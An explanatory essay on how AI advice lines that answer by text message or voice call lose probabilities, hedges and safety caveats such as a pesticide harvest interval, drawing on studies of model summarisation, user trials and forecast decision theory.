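# Conveying AI uncertainty and safety warnings by text message and voice call to people who are not experts

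## What has to fit into a text message or a phone call

Farmers, pregnant women and people in the path of bad weather have long received advice by phone, either in text messages from a ministry or charity or by dialing a number and listening to a recording. Since about 2023, some of these services have used a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. People ask questions in their own words and get answers that nobody wrote in advance. Each answer is short enough to send as a text message, a voice note or half a minute of synthetic speech. Engineers call a channel that carries this little at a time low-bandwidth.

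Omissions from a short answer matter because many of the people who receive it have nobody else to ask. Pethe (2026) reports in *An Agronomist in Every Pocket* that there is roughly one public farm adviser for every 1,150 farmers in India and one for every 5,000 in Kenya. In India, those advisers reach about 10% of farm households. Shops that sell seed and pesticide fill part of the gap, but their income depends on what they recommend.

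An adviser in the field can hesitate, check another leaf, and, before leaving, remind the farmer to wear gloves. A text message has room for only some of this, and how much depends first on the technical limits of phone networks.

### The size of the channel

An SMS, the ordinary text message, carries up to 140 bytes (1,120 bits), according to the technical standard reproduced in iTecSpec's *3 Services and service elements*. The number of characters that fit depends on the alphabet. Quectel, a maker of cellular modules, gives the limits as 160 characters in the basic Latin alphabet, at 7 bits each, and 70 in the 16-bit coding that scripts such as Devanagari (used for Hindi and Marathi) normally need.

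Seventy characters hold less Devanagari text than they seem to, because the script writes most vowels as signs attached to a consonant, and each sign counts as a character. The Hindi word for farmer, किसान, looks like three letters but uses five characters. Languages written in the Latin alphabet don't always get the full 160 characters either. Hausa has hooked letters such as ɗ and ƙ, and Kikuyu has ĩ and ũ. The basic table has none of these, and a single one switches the whole message to 16-bit coding. The sender has to either drop the marks or fit the message into 70 characters.

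3GPP, which writes the standards for mobile networks, publishes substitute character tables for Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati, Kannada and other languages. A message that uses one of these tables can hold up to 155 characters instead of 70, by the arithmetic in iTecSpec's *C.3 Example of locking shift*. But the sender's equipment and the farmer's handset both have to support the table, so a service that can't check every handset has to plan for 70 characters.

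Senders can also join several messages into one long one. Each part then uses a few bytes to let the phone put the parts back in order. The documentation for the GMS Hyber API, a commercial messaging gateway, gives 153 characters per part instead of 160 for the Latin alphabet. Where the limit is 70 characters, the same loss leaves 67. Long answers are therefore possible, but people have to read them on a small screen, and each one costs more because operators usually charge by the part.

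A phone call has no character limit and requires no reading, which is why services for people with little schooling favour it. But time is limited, and the caller hears the answer once, in order, with no way to look back at it or show it to a neighbour later. If the credit runs out, the network drops or the caller hangs up early, the caller misses the end of the answer. Many older services use IVR (interactive voice response), an automated call that plays recordings and takes replies by key or voice. An IVR line can offer to repeat the answer, and an AI line can take further questions. *Voice-First Generative AI for Impact* (Deshpande, 2025) describes a Zambian voice line on which callers followed up their first question 35% of the time, so the first answer was usually the only one they heard on that question.

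WhatsApp and smartphone apps don't have the strict length limit of text messages. Answers there are kept short by choice, for sensible reasons (small screens, low literacy, spoken replies), but someone still decides what to cut.

### A farmer asks about armyworm

Take an invented case. A farmer describes holes in the leaves of her maize and asks whether to spray for fall armyworm, a caterpillar that destroys maize across Africa and has spread to India. A decent full answer might run as follows, with all the figures made up for the purpose:

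> This looks like fall armyworm, but I am only about 70% sure. Stem borer leaves similar holes. Open the leaf funnel and look for the caterpillar and wet droppings like sawdust. If you find them, spray into the funnel. There is a 60% chance of rain in the next six hours, which would wash the spray off, so wait for a dry morning. Wear gloves, a mask, long sleeves and boots. Do not harvest for 14 days after spraying.

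The answer contains three kinds of content that people easily run together.

The 60% is the **chance of the event**, which means how likely something is to happen in the world. Here, the event is rain within six hours. The weather is uncertain no matter how good the assistant is. A probabilistic forecast gives the chance, while a deterministic forecast gives a single outcome, such as "rain today".

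The 70% is **confidence in the answer**, meaning how likely the assistant is to be right. The pest in the field is already either armyworm or stem borer, and someone could find out which in a minute by opening the leaf funnel. Voice calls add another source of doubt because software first has to turn the farmer's speech into text and may get it wrong.

The gloves and the fourteen days are **safety caveats**, meaning conditions, exceptions or danger signs without which the advice could do harm. They matter just as much when the diagnosis is uncertain. If the pest turns out to be stem borer, the farmer has still breathed in the spray, and the residue is still on the cobs.

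The first two differ in what the farmer can do about them. She can respond to a 60% chance of rain by waiting, but she should respond to 70% confidence by checking the plant or asking someone else. A hedge (a word that weakens a claim, such as "probably") can describe either case, so it doesn't tell her which response is right.

### When is a stated chance any good?

A figure like 60% is worth sending only if it means something, and there are two standard ways to find out.

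Calibration means that stated chances match how often the events occur. If it rains on about 60 of every 100 days for which the forecast gave a 60% chance, the forecast is calibrated at that level. Likewise, about 70 of every 100 diagnoses that a calibrated assistant gives with 70% confidence should be right. But a calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. Where it rains on 60% of days, a forecaster who announces 60% every morning is calibrated but doesn't help people tell which days are more likely to be wet.

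The Brier score partly closes that hole. It is the average squared gap between the stated chance and what happened, with 1 for rain and 0 for no rain, and lower is better. Suppose the forecast is 60% on ten days and it rains on six of them. Compare a service that passes on the 60% with one that shortens it to "rain":

"60%" every day: (6 × (0.6 − 1)² + 4 × (0.6 − 0)²) ÷ 10 = (0.96 + 1.44) ÷ 10 = **0.24**

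"Rain" every day: (6 × (1 − 1)² + 4 × (1 − 0)²) ÷ 10 = (0 + 4) ÷ 10 = **0.40**

Cutting the number made the score two thirds worse, even though the weather and the underlying forecast are the same in both lines. The same calculation for the diagnosis gives 0.21 for a calibrated "70% armyworm" and 0.30 for plain "armyworm".

The 60% forecast is barely better than always answering "50%", which scores 0.25. A sharper forecaster, who gave 90% on the six wet days and 10% on the four dry ones, would score 0.01. The score also measures only what the service sends, so it doesn't register when a farmer takes "60%" to mean "it will rain", even though that farmer is left with the same message as if the service had sent "it will rain".

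Neither measure applies to safety caveats such as the fourteen-day wait, because they aren't forecasts with a probability of coming true. A caveat should be judged by whether it arrived and whether the person understood it and acted on it.

### Cutting it down

The full answer is 416 characters long, which takes three joined messages in the basic Latin alphabet. A text of the same length in Devanagari would take seven. Read aloud at an ordinary 150 words a minute, the answer lasts about half a minute, and the rule about harvesting takes up the last three seconds. A caller who hangs up after "wait for a dry morning" has heard a complete plan but neither of the safety rules. The service could put those rules first, but the caller would then have to listen to the advice about gloves and boots before learning what is eating the maize.

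Here is an attempt at a single Latin-alphabet message, 159 characters long:

> Likely fall armyworm. Check leaf funnel for caterpillars, then spray into it. Rain likely today: wait for a dry morning. Wear gloves, mask. No harvest 14 days.

This message fits a surprising amount into 160 characters, but some of the meaning has been lost. The 70% and the 60% have both become "likely", so the pest and the weather now look equally uncertain. The message no longer mentions stem borer, which was the reason for checking. "If you find them, spray" has become "check, then spray", which reads as two tasks to do in order, whereas the original let the farmer keep her money if she found no pests. The advice about boots and long sleeves is gone. "No harvest 14 days" omits "after spraying", so a farmer who waits four days for dry weather may start counting from the wrong day.

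At 70 characters the choices get ugly. English letters stand in for Devanagari here, since only the budget matters:

> Armyworm. Spray on a dry morning. Gloves, mask. No harvest for 14 days

The message is exactly 70 characters long without the final full stop. It keeps both safety rules in some form but none of the doubt. The diagnosis is now a flat statement, and the suggestion to look inside the plant is gone. The chance of rain has become an instruction, which may well be the most useful form for it, though the farmer now has to judge for herself which morning will stay dry. A different editor might have kept "maybe" and the check, and dropped the fourteen days. The message would then include the uncertainty about the pest but give no warning about residue on food.

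Nothing in the finished text shows that a cut took place, and that seems to me the nastiest feature of the whole business.

Language models, like people, drop qualifications when they shorten text, and a service that tells its model to be brief lets the model determine what to drop. If the message leaves out the waiting period before harvest, a farmer who has never heard of one won't call back to ask how long it is.

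### Who gets advice this way in late 2026

India's central government runs an AI farm helpline called Bharat-VISTAAR, which the agriculture minister, Shivraj Singh Chouhan, launched in February 2026. ICAR (2026), the national agricultural research council, announced that farmers can reach it by phone. They dial 155261 from any phone, without an app or internet connection. Free Press Journal quoted Chouhan as saying, "Ask and get straight answers, 155261 number for every farmer." It also reported that the line worked in Hindi and English at launch, with 11 Indian languages planned.

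The southern state of Telangana signed an agreement on 12 November 2026 to bring the service to its farmers in Telugu. The state's agriculture minister said that people with basic phones would get it by voice call and that a WhatsApp version should follow within 45 to 60 days, according to the Telugu newspaper Andhrajyothy (2026). Farmers in the state can also get monsoon forecasts on WhatsApp as text, voice notes and images. Evidence Action's *AI Access Initiative supports Telangana's AI weather advisory for farmers* describes the model behind these forecasts as probabilistic, forecasting up to four weeks ahead. The forecasts follow the monsoon messages sent to Indian farmers' phones in 2025.

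Other Indian services need a smartphone. MahaVISTAAR-AI, a chatbot run by the state of Maharashtra that takes questions by voice or text, has been downloaded more than 3 million times. The World Bank's *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026) describes its replies as short and clear, with the source of the information shown, a caveat that would not fit in a 70-character text. FarmerChat, from the nonprofit Digital Green, covers five countries and 15 languages, according to the Rockefeller Foundation. In India it is available in five languages and has passed 1 million users, according to Rural Voice's *Digital Green's AI Farming Assistant Crosses 10 Lakh Users*. Those users have asked over 3 million questions, or about three each, so many of them can't have had much chance to learn when to doubt its answers.

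In Africa, basic phones matter more. Viamo, a social enterprise that runs free information lines with mobile operators, began testing an AI voice line called Ask Viamo Anything in Zambia in May 2023. Deshpande reports that about 36,000 people had asked it about 614,000 questions by January 2025. The line worked only in English, the first language of about 2% of Zambians. Viamo instructs the model to keep replies concise, easy to understand and actionable. Government agencies approve the recordings on Viamo's ordinary Zambian service before callers hear them, but the AI composes its answers during the call, and Viamo doesn't fully control their quality. Pilots have followed in Botswana, Ghana, Nigeria, the Democratic Republic of Congo (in French) and Pakistan (in Urdu), and in some markets the assistant also takes questions by SMS, as Techsoma reported.

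The largest of the African health services works by text message. PROMPTS, run by the Kenya-based nonprofit Jacaranda Health, answers questions from pregnant women and new mothers and has reached more than 3.8 million of them. It launched in Kano, in northern Nigeria, in March 2026, in Hausa and English, with an initial target of 25,000 mothers. eHealth Africa (2026), the local partner, says the designers chose SMS to get around limited internet access. The model answers common questions automatically and sends higher-risk ones to trained nurses, according to the project's entry at MIT Solve, a prize programme.

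More services are in development. Jhpiego, a health nonprofit, is developing an AI hotline with Viamo in Mozambique for people who look after children living with HIV. PATH's *New trial in Nigeria evaluates voice-based hotline* announced a test of a similar line for rural health workers. In October, *Lesotho Developing AI Chatbot to Advise Farmers* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that Lesotho's government is building a chatbot for farmers.

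### Three answers to the shortage of space

People who design such services can defend three different policies, and at 70 characters each policy produces a different text about the same maize.

- **Tell people the chance** and let them weigh it against what they know of their own field and purse: "Armyworm 70% likely. Rain 60% likely in 6 hours, washes off spray."
- **Tell people what to do**, with the odds already worked into the instruction, and spend the space saved on safety: "Armyworm. Spray on a dry morning. Gloves, mask. No harvest for 14 days"
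- **Answer only when sure**, and pass the rest to a person, which means that the assistant abstains whenever its confidence is too low: "Not sure what pest this is. Do not spray yet. An adviser will call you"

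## Where hedges and warnings are lost on the way to the user

Each of the three policies depends on a few words reaching the user: "60%" in the first, "no harvest for 14 days" in the second and "not sure" in the third. Software may shorten the model's answer, translate it and read it aloud before a farmer hears it. She understands as much of it as she can, and may then repeat her version to a neighbour. Hedges and warnings can be lost at any of these steps.

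Researchers have measured most of the steps separately, mainly in ordinary chat or document editing, where answers are long and usually in English. Of the studies below, only the work on seasonal forecasts concerns advice on its way to rural people, and AI played no part in the loss there. One small experiment used a spoken assistant. None of the studies followed an answer through a working SMS or phone service, so their percentages may indicate which steps lose hedges and warnings, but not how often this would happen on a helpline.

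### Rainfall forecasts lost their odds before AI

Since the late 1990s, regional climate forums across the developing world have published forecasts for the coming rainy season as three probabilities. Forecasters sort past seasons by rainfall and split them into equal thirds, called below normal, normal and above normal. Without a forecast, each third has a 33% chance. In an invented example, a forecast changes those chances to 25%, 40% and 35%.

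Rural people often never hear the three probabilities in a seasonal rainfall forecast. According to *Flexible forecast presentation overcomes longstanding obstacles to using probabilistic seasonal forecasts* (2022), forecasts in many countries are reduced to the one or two most likely categories before they reach them, so they hear a sentence such as "rainfall will be normal to above-normal".

With the invented odds, that sentence turns a 75% chance into a promise. It also sounds like news, although the chance was already 67% before the forecast. If the 75% is calibrated, its Brier score, where lower is better, will average 0.188 over many such seasons, compared with 0.194 for the long-run 67% and 0.25 for the promise. So a farmer who never received the forecast and went by the long-run odds would be better informed than one who believed the message.

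People also interpret the word "normal" differently. The same review cites research in which Zimbabwean farmers regarded most years as below normal, while Namibian farmers counted some unusually wet years as normal. Ethiopia's weather service interprets the percentages as shares of land area. In the review, Columbia University researchers present their own replacement for the three categories, and they give no count to support "often".

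For *Communicating Uncertainty in Climate Information for China*, Taylor, Grainger and colleagues (2021) interviewed 13 Chinese seasonal forecasters, six of whom had supplied forecasts directly to decision makers. Those six said that formal forecasts rarely included numerical probabilities. Of six people who received seasonal forecasts, only one got any probabilities, and those were in words such as "likely". The recipients worked in water, energy and city organisations, so the probabilities were usually lost well before a forecast could reach a village.

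Several of the forecasters thought they should provide probabilities but believed that users preferred a single answer, which was not true of all users. The users all knew that forecasts can be wrong. Those who had a working relationship with the forecasters also discussed reliability with them informally, but a farmer who receives a text message has no forecaster to call.

### The answer as the model writes it

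Some warnings never reach the user because the model doesn't write them. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 health questions from common web searches to models released between 2022 and 2025, asking each question three times. They counted disclaimers, meaning explicit statements that the model is not a medical professional. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2022, included one in 26.3% of its answers. The average fell to 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. Across all years, answers to questions about the safety of medicines included disclaimers least often, at 2.5%.

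The decline sounds worse than it is, because Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor. Studies that did count it found that it was common. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis (2026) sent 227 real patient questions to four models in July 2025. Of the 908 answers, 97% indicated that the person should consult a professional, and the wording was more urgent for more urgent cases.

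Flathers, Noorily and colleagues published a larger audit, *Curbside Chatbots*, in November 2026. They collected 35,055 answers from 41 models to mental-health questions. When the question came from a patient or a relative, 95% of the answers recommended a professional and 14% included a disclaimer. Twenty-one of the models gave a disclaimer in fewer than 2% of answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus gave one in 91%.

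So the models mostly stopped saying that they were AIs but kept telling people to see an expert. In a short message, the AI disclaimer is probably the right sentence to drop. "I am an AI, not a doctor." uses 25 characters, more than a third of a 70-character text, and is the same whether the answer is right or wrong. A referral is more useful if there is someone to see. Where farm advisers are as scarce as in Kenya, nobody may be able to follow the advice to "ask an expert". Neither sentence replaces a safety caveat like the fourteen-day wait.

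Reis also compared the length of answers with the strength of their referrals and found almost no relationship. This is reassuring only for long answers, because even Claude Sonnet 4, which gave the shortest answers of the four models, averaged 215 words, nearly three times the length of the uncut armyworm answer.

Another result from Flathers and colleagues matters more for short messages. They had 29 of the models rate treatments as a first choice for each case, on a scale from −3 to +3. Of the 621 treatments recommended in at least 5% of answers, 83 had an average rating below zero. The models usually attached conditions when they recommended such a treatment. For instance, deep brain stimulation is for illness that has not responded to any other treatment. If a message leaves out the condition, the person receives a recommendation that the models rated as a poor first choice.

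### Shortening the answer

Summaries of scientific papers give the clearest view of what models drop. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by 10 models with the original texts. They looked for three changes that make a conclusion broader:

- dropping a quantity, so that a result about some patients becomes a claim about patients in general
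- moving a result from the past tense to the present
- turning a finding into a recommendation

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this kind. When models summarized the same abstracts, the number rose to 65 for ChatGPT-4o and 89 for LLaMA 3.3 70B, but only to 31 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For full medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with those by expert writers at a medical digest, and the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries. Explicitly asking the models to avoid inaccuracies increased the number of broad conclusions for some of them, from 65 to 80 for ChatGPT-4o and from 46 to 87 for DeepSeek.

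Some of these changes are harmless. An advice line exists to turn findings into recommendations, so a farmer loses nothing merely because "farmers who sprayed early lost less maize" becomes "spray early". But the most common change was to leave out the quantity, which conveys the odds. *Generics in science communication* found that models rated sweeping, unquantified scientific claims higher than either laypeople or experts did, which may explain why models write them.

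Medical notes allow a more direct test, because doctors write "possible pneumonia" or "cannot exclude" on purpose. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, marked 9,184 such phrases in 1,200 clinical documents. They had three models either summarise each document for another clinician or rewrite it in plain language for the patient. For each model, the last column below is the product of the two before it.

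| Task | Findings still present | Of these, certainty unchanged | Present with certainty unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary for a clinician | 50–55% | 43–46% | 23–24% |
| Plain-language version for the patient | 33–48% | 34–39% | 11–18% |

A good summary leaves things out, so not every missing finding is an error, but changes in certainty are harder to excuse. About two in five of the findings that remained became flat statements, while only 1–2% became more doubtful. These figures are rough because about a third of the marked phrases were plain negatives such as "no evidence of", and the software that picked out the phrases was right about 82% of the time. But marking errors alone are unlikely to explain why the changes went so heavily towards certainty.

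When Du and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash directly how certain a phrase was, it chose the right one of five levels 78% of the time. It still dropped many hedges when given other tasks, so the loss wasn't due to an inability to recognise them.

Lack of space does not fully explain these losses, so sending longer messages may not be enough to prevent them. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to paraphrase single sentences from scientific papers, with no need to shorten them, and 38–64% of the paraphrases expressed a different degree of certainty from the original. The figure reached 75% when the models rewrote the sentences as newspaper copy. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, and differences in length did not fully account for the pattern.

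Larger models also changed the certainty of sentences when turning them into news. Claude Opus 4.7 did so for 56% of sentences and Gemini 3.5 Flash for 70%. Another model judged which text in each pair sounded more certain. Belem and colleagues checked its judgments against those of 129 people, who agreed with one another only weakly (about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). The percentages are therefore rough, but most of their tests showed a shift toward greater certainty, and Du and colleagues found the same shift by a different method.

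The kind of hedge lost may matter as much as the number lost. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) examined summaries of Japanese video transcripts, in which conversational hedges became rarer and formal ones slightly more common. A voice line needs the opposite, because a caller with little schooling is more likely to notice the doubt in "I think it's armyworm, but I'm not certain" than in a phrase from a research report.

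### Asking for a short answer in the first place

A service can also tell the model to be brief from the start. In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) tested the effect on 17 models, using questions in English, French and Spanish. Some of the questions rested on satire or false reports, so the right response was to reject the premise. With an instruction such as "Answer the question briefly", 11 models did significantly worse at resisting misinformation, by up to 20%.

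Short answers probably lose corrections because correcting someone takes more room than agreeing. Suppose a caller asks which antibiotic to take for flu. Naming an antibiotic takes one word, but a good answer has to explain that antibiotics don't work against the flu virus, then say what to do instead and when to see a nurse. This kind of question must be common on a helpline, because people who need advice often start with a wrong idea about their problem.

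Some evidence, however, suggests that shorter answers can be more accurate. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, limited models to 50 words on mathematical problems and 10 on reading questions. The accuracy of the large models rose from about 40% to 66%, apparently because long answers had led to mistakes. But this was on 115 of 1,485 problems, which Hakim had picked because large models did worse on them than small ones. Almost any change of instructions has room to improve results on questions that a model tends to fail. Brevity also brought the large models no closer to the small ones on questions that required combining several sentences of a passage.

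Brief answers may well be more accurate when the question is sound and has one right answer, such as how many days to wait after spraying, but they are risky when the question itself needs correcting first.

### Translation and plain language

A service that runs its model in English has to translate the farmer's question into English and the answer back. Languages express possibility differently, so even a competent translation can make a hedge unclear. *Lost in Machine Translation* (2019) gives the example of German *können*, which can mean either that something might happen or that someone is able to do it. Hindi *saknā* and Swahili *kuweza* have the same two uses. A translator working from any of these words has to guess from context which meaning the speaker intended.

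Outright errors are worse. *ACES* (2022), a collection of deliberately faulty translations, includes a German sentence saying that a freedom "could end", paired with an English version saying that it "will end". It tests whether the automatic scores that engineers use to grade translations reflect the difference. The researchers wrote the errors themselves, so the collection shows what such a mistake looks like but not how often real systems make it. Neither work measures the loss of hedges in translation between English and the languages of the farm and health lines, which is a large gap in the evidence.

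Plain-language rewriting has better data, but the results conflict. Du and colleagues found it the more destructive of the two tasks. Belem and colleagues gave five models single sentences from radiology reports and found that simplifying them for patients changed the certainty in 13–27% of cases. Four of the models changed it less often when simplifying than when doing ordinary paraphrasing. Text length may explain part of the difference. Du's documents averaged 572 words, and a model that reorganises a whole document has far more chances to separate "possible" from "pneumonia" than one that handles a single sentence. Condensing a long guideline into one text message for an advice service is closer to Du's task.

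### Mishearing and hanging up

On a phone call, the right warning can be lost before the model writes anything. If the speech recognition software mishears the question, the caller gets a fluent answer to a different question, with caveats for a problem she doesn't have.

Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary (2021), in *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, tested two defences on 32 people, who read questions about medicines aloud to a simulated voice assistant controlled by a researcher. The assistant repeated each question back, either correctly or in a garbled form modelled on real mistakes by Apple's Siri. It then gave advice that the researchers knew could be harmful. After some answers, it added a spoken warning not to act before talking to a physician.

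People who heard the spoken warning were far more likely to say they would contact a health professional first. Hearing the question garbled also made people less inclined to follow the advice, but that effect was only just statistically significant. It seems that some people will still take the advice after hearing clear proof that the machine misunderstood them.

These 32 people had advantages that many callers lack. Two thirds had college degrees, and nearly all had adequate health literacy. They were also reporting what they would do in an imagined situation. Bickmore and colleagues included only native English speakers because commercial assistants had misheard non-native speakers extremely often in an earlier pilot. Callers to an English-only Zambian line are much more like the speakers who were excluded.

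Everyone in the experiment also listened to the end, which real callers may not do. Suppose that every five seconds, one in twenty of the remaining callers hangs up or loses the connection (an invented rate). After half a minute, 26% would be gone and would have missed a harvest rule given in the last three seconds. If the rule came in the first five seconds, about 5% would miss it. The real rate will differ from line to line, but operators can calculate it from their call records, so this is one of the easier losses to measure.

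### What people take from the answer

A user can receive a complete answer and still not be helped by it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial run at Oxford with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read a medical scenario written by doctors, then decided what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Three groups had to consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used their usual methods, mostly web searches and their own knowledge.

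When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high in the control group, which had no chatbot, as among chatbot users. The models alone chose the right next step 56.3% of the time. Their users did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

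In the transcripts, a relevant condition came up in 66–73% of the conversations, depending on the model. So out of every 100 cases, the models could have named a relevant condition in about 95 and did so in about 69, but the participants wrote one down in at most 34.

The drop from 95 to 69 happened when people described their problem to the chatbot. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important information, and the chatbot often never got it. Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar terms, and the chatbot sent one of them to emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room.

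The drop from 69 to 34 happened between the chatbots' replies and the participants' answers. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed 1.3, of which 39% were correct, so their choices were only slightly more accurate than the chatbots' full set of suggestions. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Whether such confidence deserves trust is a separate problem, but if a model states everything in the same confident tone, people can't use its tone to tell which suggestions are more likely to be correct.

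Newer models have since replaced all three and may be better at asking for missing details. The trial also used ordinary chat on a screen, where people could write as much as they liked and reread the answer. A text line makes the first drop harder to avoid, since a farmer who pays for each message has a reason to leave out details. It could make the second drop smaller or larger. A short answer with one suggestion means she doesn't have to choose among several, but if that suggestion is wrong, she has no others to consider.

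Ordinary testing would have missed the problem. The models scored above 80% on some sets of medical exam questions, but people using them scored below 20% on a scenario about the same subject. When the researchers had a language model play the participant, it also did better than the real people.

### Passing it on

People who ask for advice usually pass it on to others. The case of the forecast offices in China shows how officials leave out the odds when they pass on a forecast, but there is no comparable evidence about neighbours retelling advice. The closest substitute is a study by Belem and colleagues, who had models paraphrase their own output five times in a row. When the sentences came from radiology reports, Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of them more certain after one round and 40% after five, while the share that became less certain barely changed. With scientific findings, most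 of the change came in the first round.

People may change the certainty of a message less often than models do. News articles by journalists differed in certainty from the original scientific findings 24% of the time, compared with 44–75% for the models' versions of the same findings, though the journalists were doing a different job under different conditions. Belem and colleagues found no earlier study that isolated what happens to certainty when people pass the same message along a chain.

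## The case for telling people the chance

Suppose a forecast office works out that seed sown this week has a 30% chance of failing, because the first rains may stop. It can send farmers that number, or it can decide for them and send "plant" or "wait".

The argument for sending the number starts from the fact that an office with a list of phone numbers doesn't know how well each household could cope with a dry spell. A farmer with irrigation or drought-tolerant seed can get through a dry fortnight. A household with a wage coming in can recover from losing a sowing, but one that lives off a single field may not.

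In *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) make the most complete case for telling people the chance. They designed the monsoon forecasts that India's agriculture ministry sent to 38 million farmers in 2025. They treat the choice of message as a decision theory problem in which the sender wants the best for every farmer, and knows more than the farmers about the weather but less about their farms.

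### Two farmers and one forecast

Two hypothetical farmers must decide whether to sow now or wait for steadier rain. Waiting costs each 2,000 rupees because the season will be shorter. If they sow now and the seed fails, farmer A loses 10,000 rupees, but farmer B has spare seed and loses 4,000.

Call the cost of protecting oneself C, the loss that protection prevents L, and the chance of the bad event p. Someone who protects pays C every time. Someone who takes the risk loses L in a share p of cases, which comes to p × L on average. So protecting is the cheaper choice when

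p × L > C, or p > C ÷ L

The fraction C ÷ L is the **action threshold**. It is 2,000 ÷ 10,000, or 20%, for A and 2,000 ÷ 4,000, or 50%, for B. At a 30% chance of failure, planting would cost A 3,000 rupees on average and B 1,200, so A should wait and B should plant. The instruction "wait" would leave B 800 rupees worse off on average, and "plant" would leave A 1,000 worse off. "Seed sown now has a 30% chance of failing" suits both and takes 41 characters.

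The damage is easier to see over many seasons. Suppose the forecast chance of failure is 10% in a third of seasons, 30% in another third and 60% in the rest. The table shows each farmer's average loss per season in rupees, including the cost of waiting, if they follow every instruction they get.

| What the farmers receive | Farmer A | Farmer B |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 2,000 | 1,333 |
| "Wait" if the chance is above 20%, otherwise "plant" | 1,667 | 1,467 |
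| "Wait" if the chance is above 50%, otherwise "plant" | 2,000 | 1,200 |
| The chance itself | 1,667 | 1,200 |

Without a forecast, both go by the long-run chance of 33%, so A always waits and B always plants. If B follows an instruction chosen to suit A, he does worse than with no forecast. If he knew how the office chose the instruction, he would ignore it, because "wait" then covers seasons with an average chance of 45%, which is below his threshold for waiting. An instruction chosen to suit B doesn't help A.

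Even an office that had every farmer's accounts could get the threshold wrong, because losing the same sum hurts some people more than others. In an example from Aitken and colleagues, a farmer earns 100 in a normal year without crop insurance and 81 with it. In a drought, she earns 0 without it and 16 with it. If she cares only about her average income, she should buy insurance when the chance of drought is above 54%. But for a poor farmer, avoiding a year with no income matters more than earning slightly more in a good year. Aitken and colleagues represent this by using the square root of income to measure how well off she is, which lowers the threshold to 20%.

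Suppose the forecast gives a 50% chance of drought in one year out of five and no chance in the other four. The cautious farmer buys insurance only in the risky years. Her average income drops from 90 to 89.7, but she is better off by her own standards, so a trial that measured only profits would make the forecast look harmful. Aitken and colleagues therefore recommend measuring whether farmers change their decisions. That test is reliable only if farmers have understood the forecast, since people who misread a message may change their decisions too.

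### Why the number can't do worse than the verdict

In the table, the row for the chance itself is best or equal best for both farmers, and would be for any other costs. This follows from a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, used "experiment" for any procedure whose result bears on an unknown fact. He called one experiment more informative than another if it lets people do at least as well whatever actions are open to them and whatever they stand to lose. He showed that this holds whenever someone could produce the second experiment's result from the first's alone. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, extended the theory to experiments with infinitely many possible outcomes.

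A one-line verdict gives less information than the chance behind it. Anyone who knows that the chance is 60% and the office's cut-off is 50% can work out that the verdict is "wait", but nobody can work out the 60% from "wait" alone. So a farmer who receives the chance and knows the cut-off can always follow the office's verdict, and she never has to do worse than a farmer who receives only the verdict. She can do better if her own cut-off differs from the office's.

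Aitken and colleagues apply this to forecasts in their Proposition 1. If a forecast is calibrated, each farmer does at least as well on average when told the chances as when told only a single outcome drawn from them. A farmer who knows the chance picks the best action for it, and a farmer who knows only the single outcome can at most match her. Because this holds for every chance, it also holds on average over all the forecasts.

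Real forecasts show the same pattern. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs its weather model many times from slightly different starting points, and the share of runs with rain gives a chance of rain. ECMWF's *Decisions decisions* compares decisions based on these runs with those based on the centre's single high-resolution forecast. The runs were worth more to users at every action threshold.

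The theorem compares a chance with a verdict drawn from that chance, and assumes that nothing else in the message changes. That assumption may not hold in a 70-character text. In the armyworm example, the number may take the place of "no harvest for 14 days". Nobody can derive the harvest rule from the chance of rain, or the chance of rain from the harvest rule, so neither text is a reduced version of the other. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that Blackwell's ranking is only a partial order, and it leaves pairs like this unranked. The theorem supports replacing "likely" with "60%", which is shorter and conveys more, but it doesn't support deleting a safety caveat to fit the number in.

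It also assumes that people can use the number. Whether farmers with little schooling understand a percentage is a matter for experiments.

### What the number has to include

A calibrated chance can still mislead someone who knows something the forecaster has not taken into account. Farmers in a grid square centred on Telangana, India, might ask on 26 June whether the monsoon will start in the next week. Based on the historical record, the chance is 9%. But if the rains have not yet come, Aitken and colleagues calculate that it is 42%.

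Both figures come from the same history. The monsoon starts in that week in about 9 years out of 100. The two percentages imply that it has already started by 26 June in roughly 79 of those 100 years. A farmer looking at dry fields knows that this is one of the other 21 years, so the chance that the monsoon starts that week is 9 out of 21, or about 42%.

She may have a sound sense of this without doing any arithmetic. If she then takes a text giving a 9% chance at face value, she replaces a good estimate with a bad one. Their Proposition 2 shows that no farmer is worse off on average for receiving a forecast if it is calibrated and already includes whatever weather information farmers assume it includes. A farmer can gain only if the forecast also contains information that is new to her.

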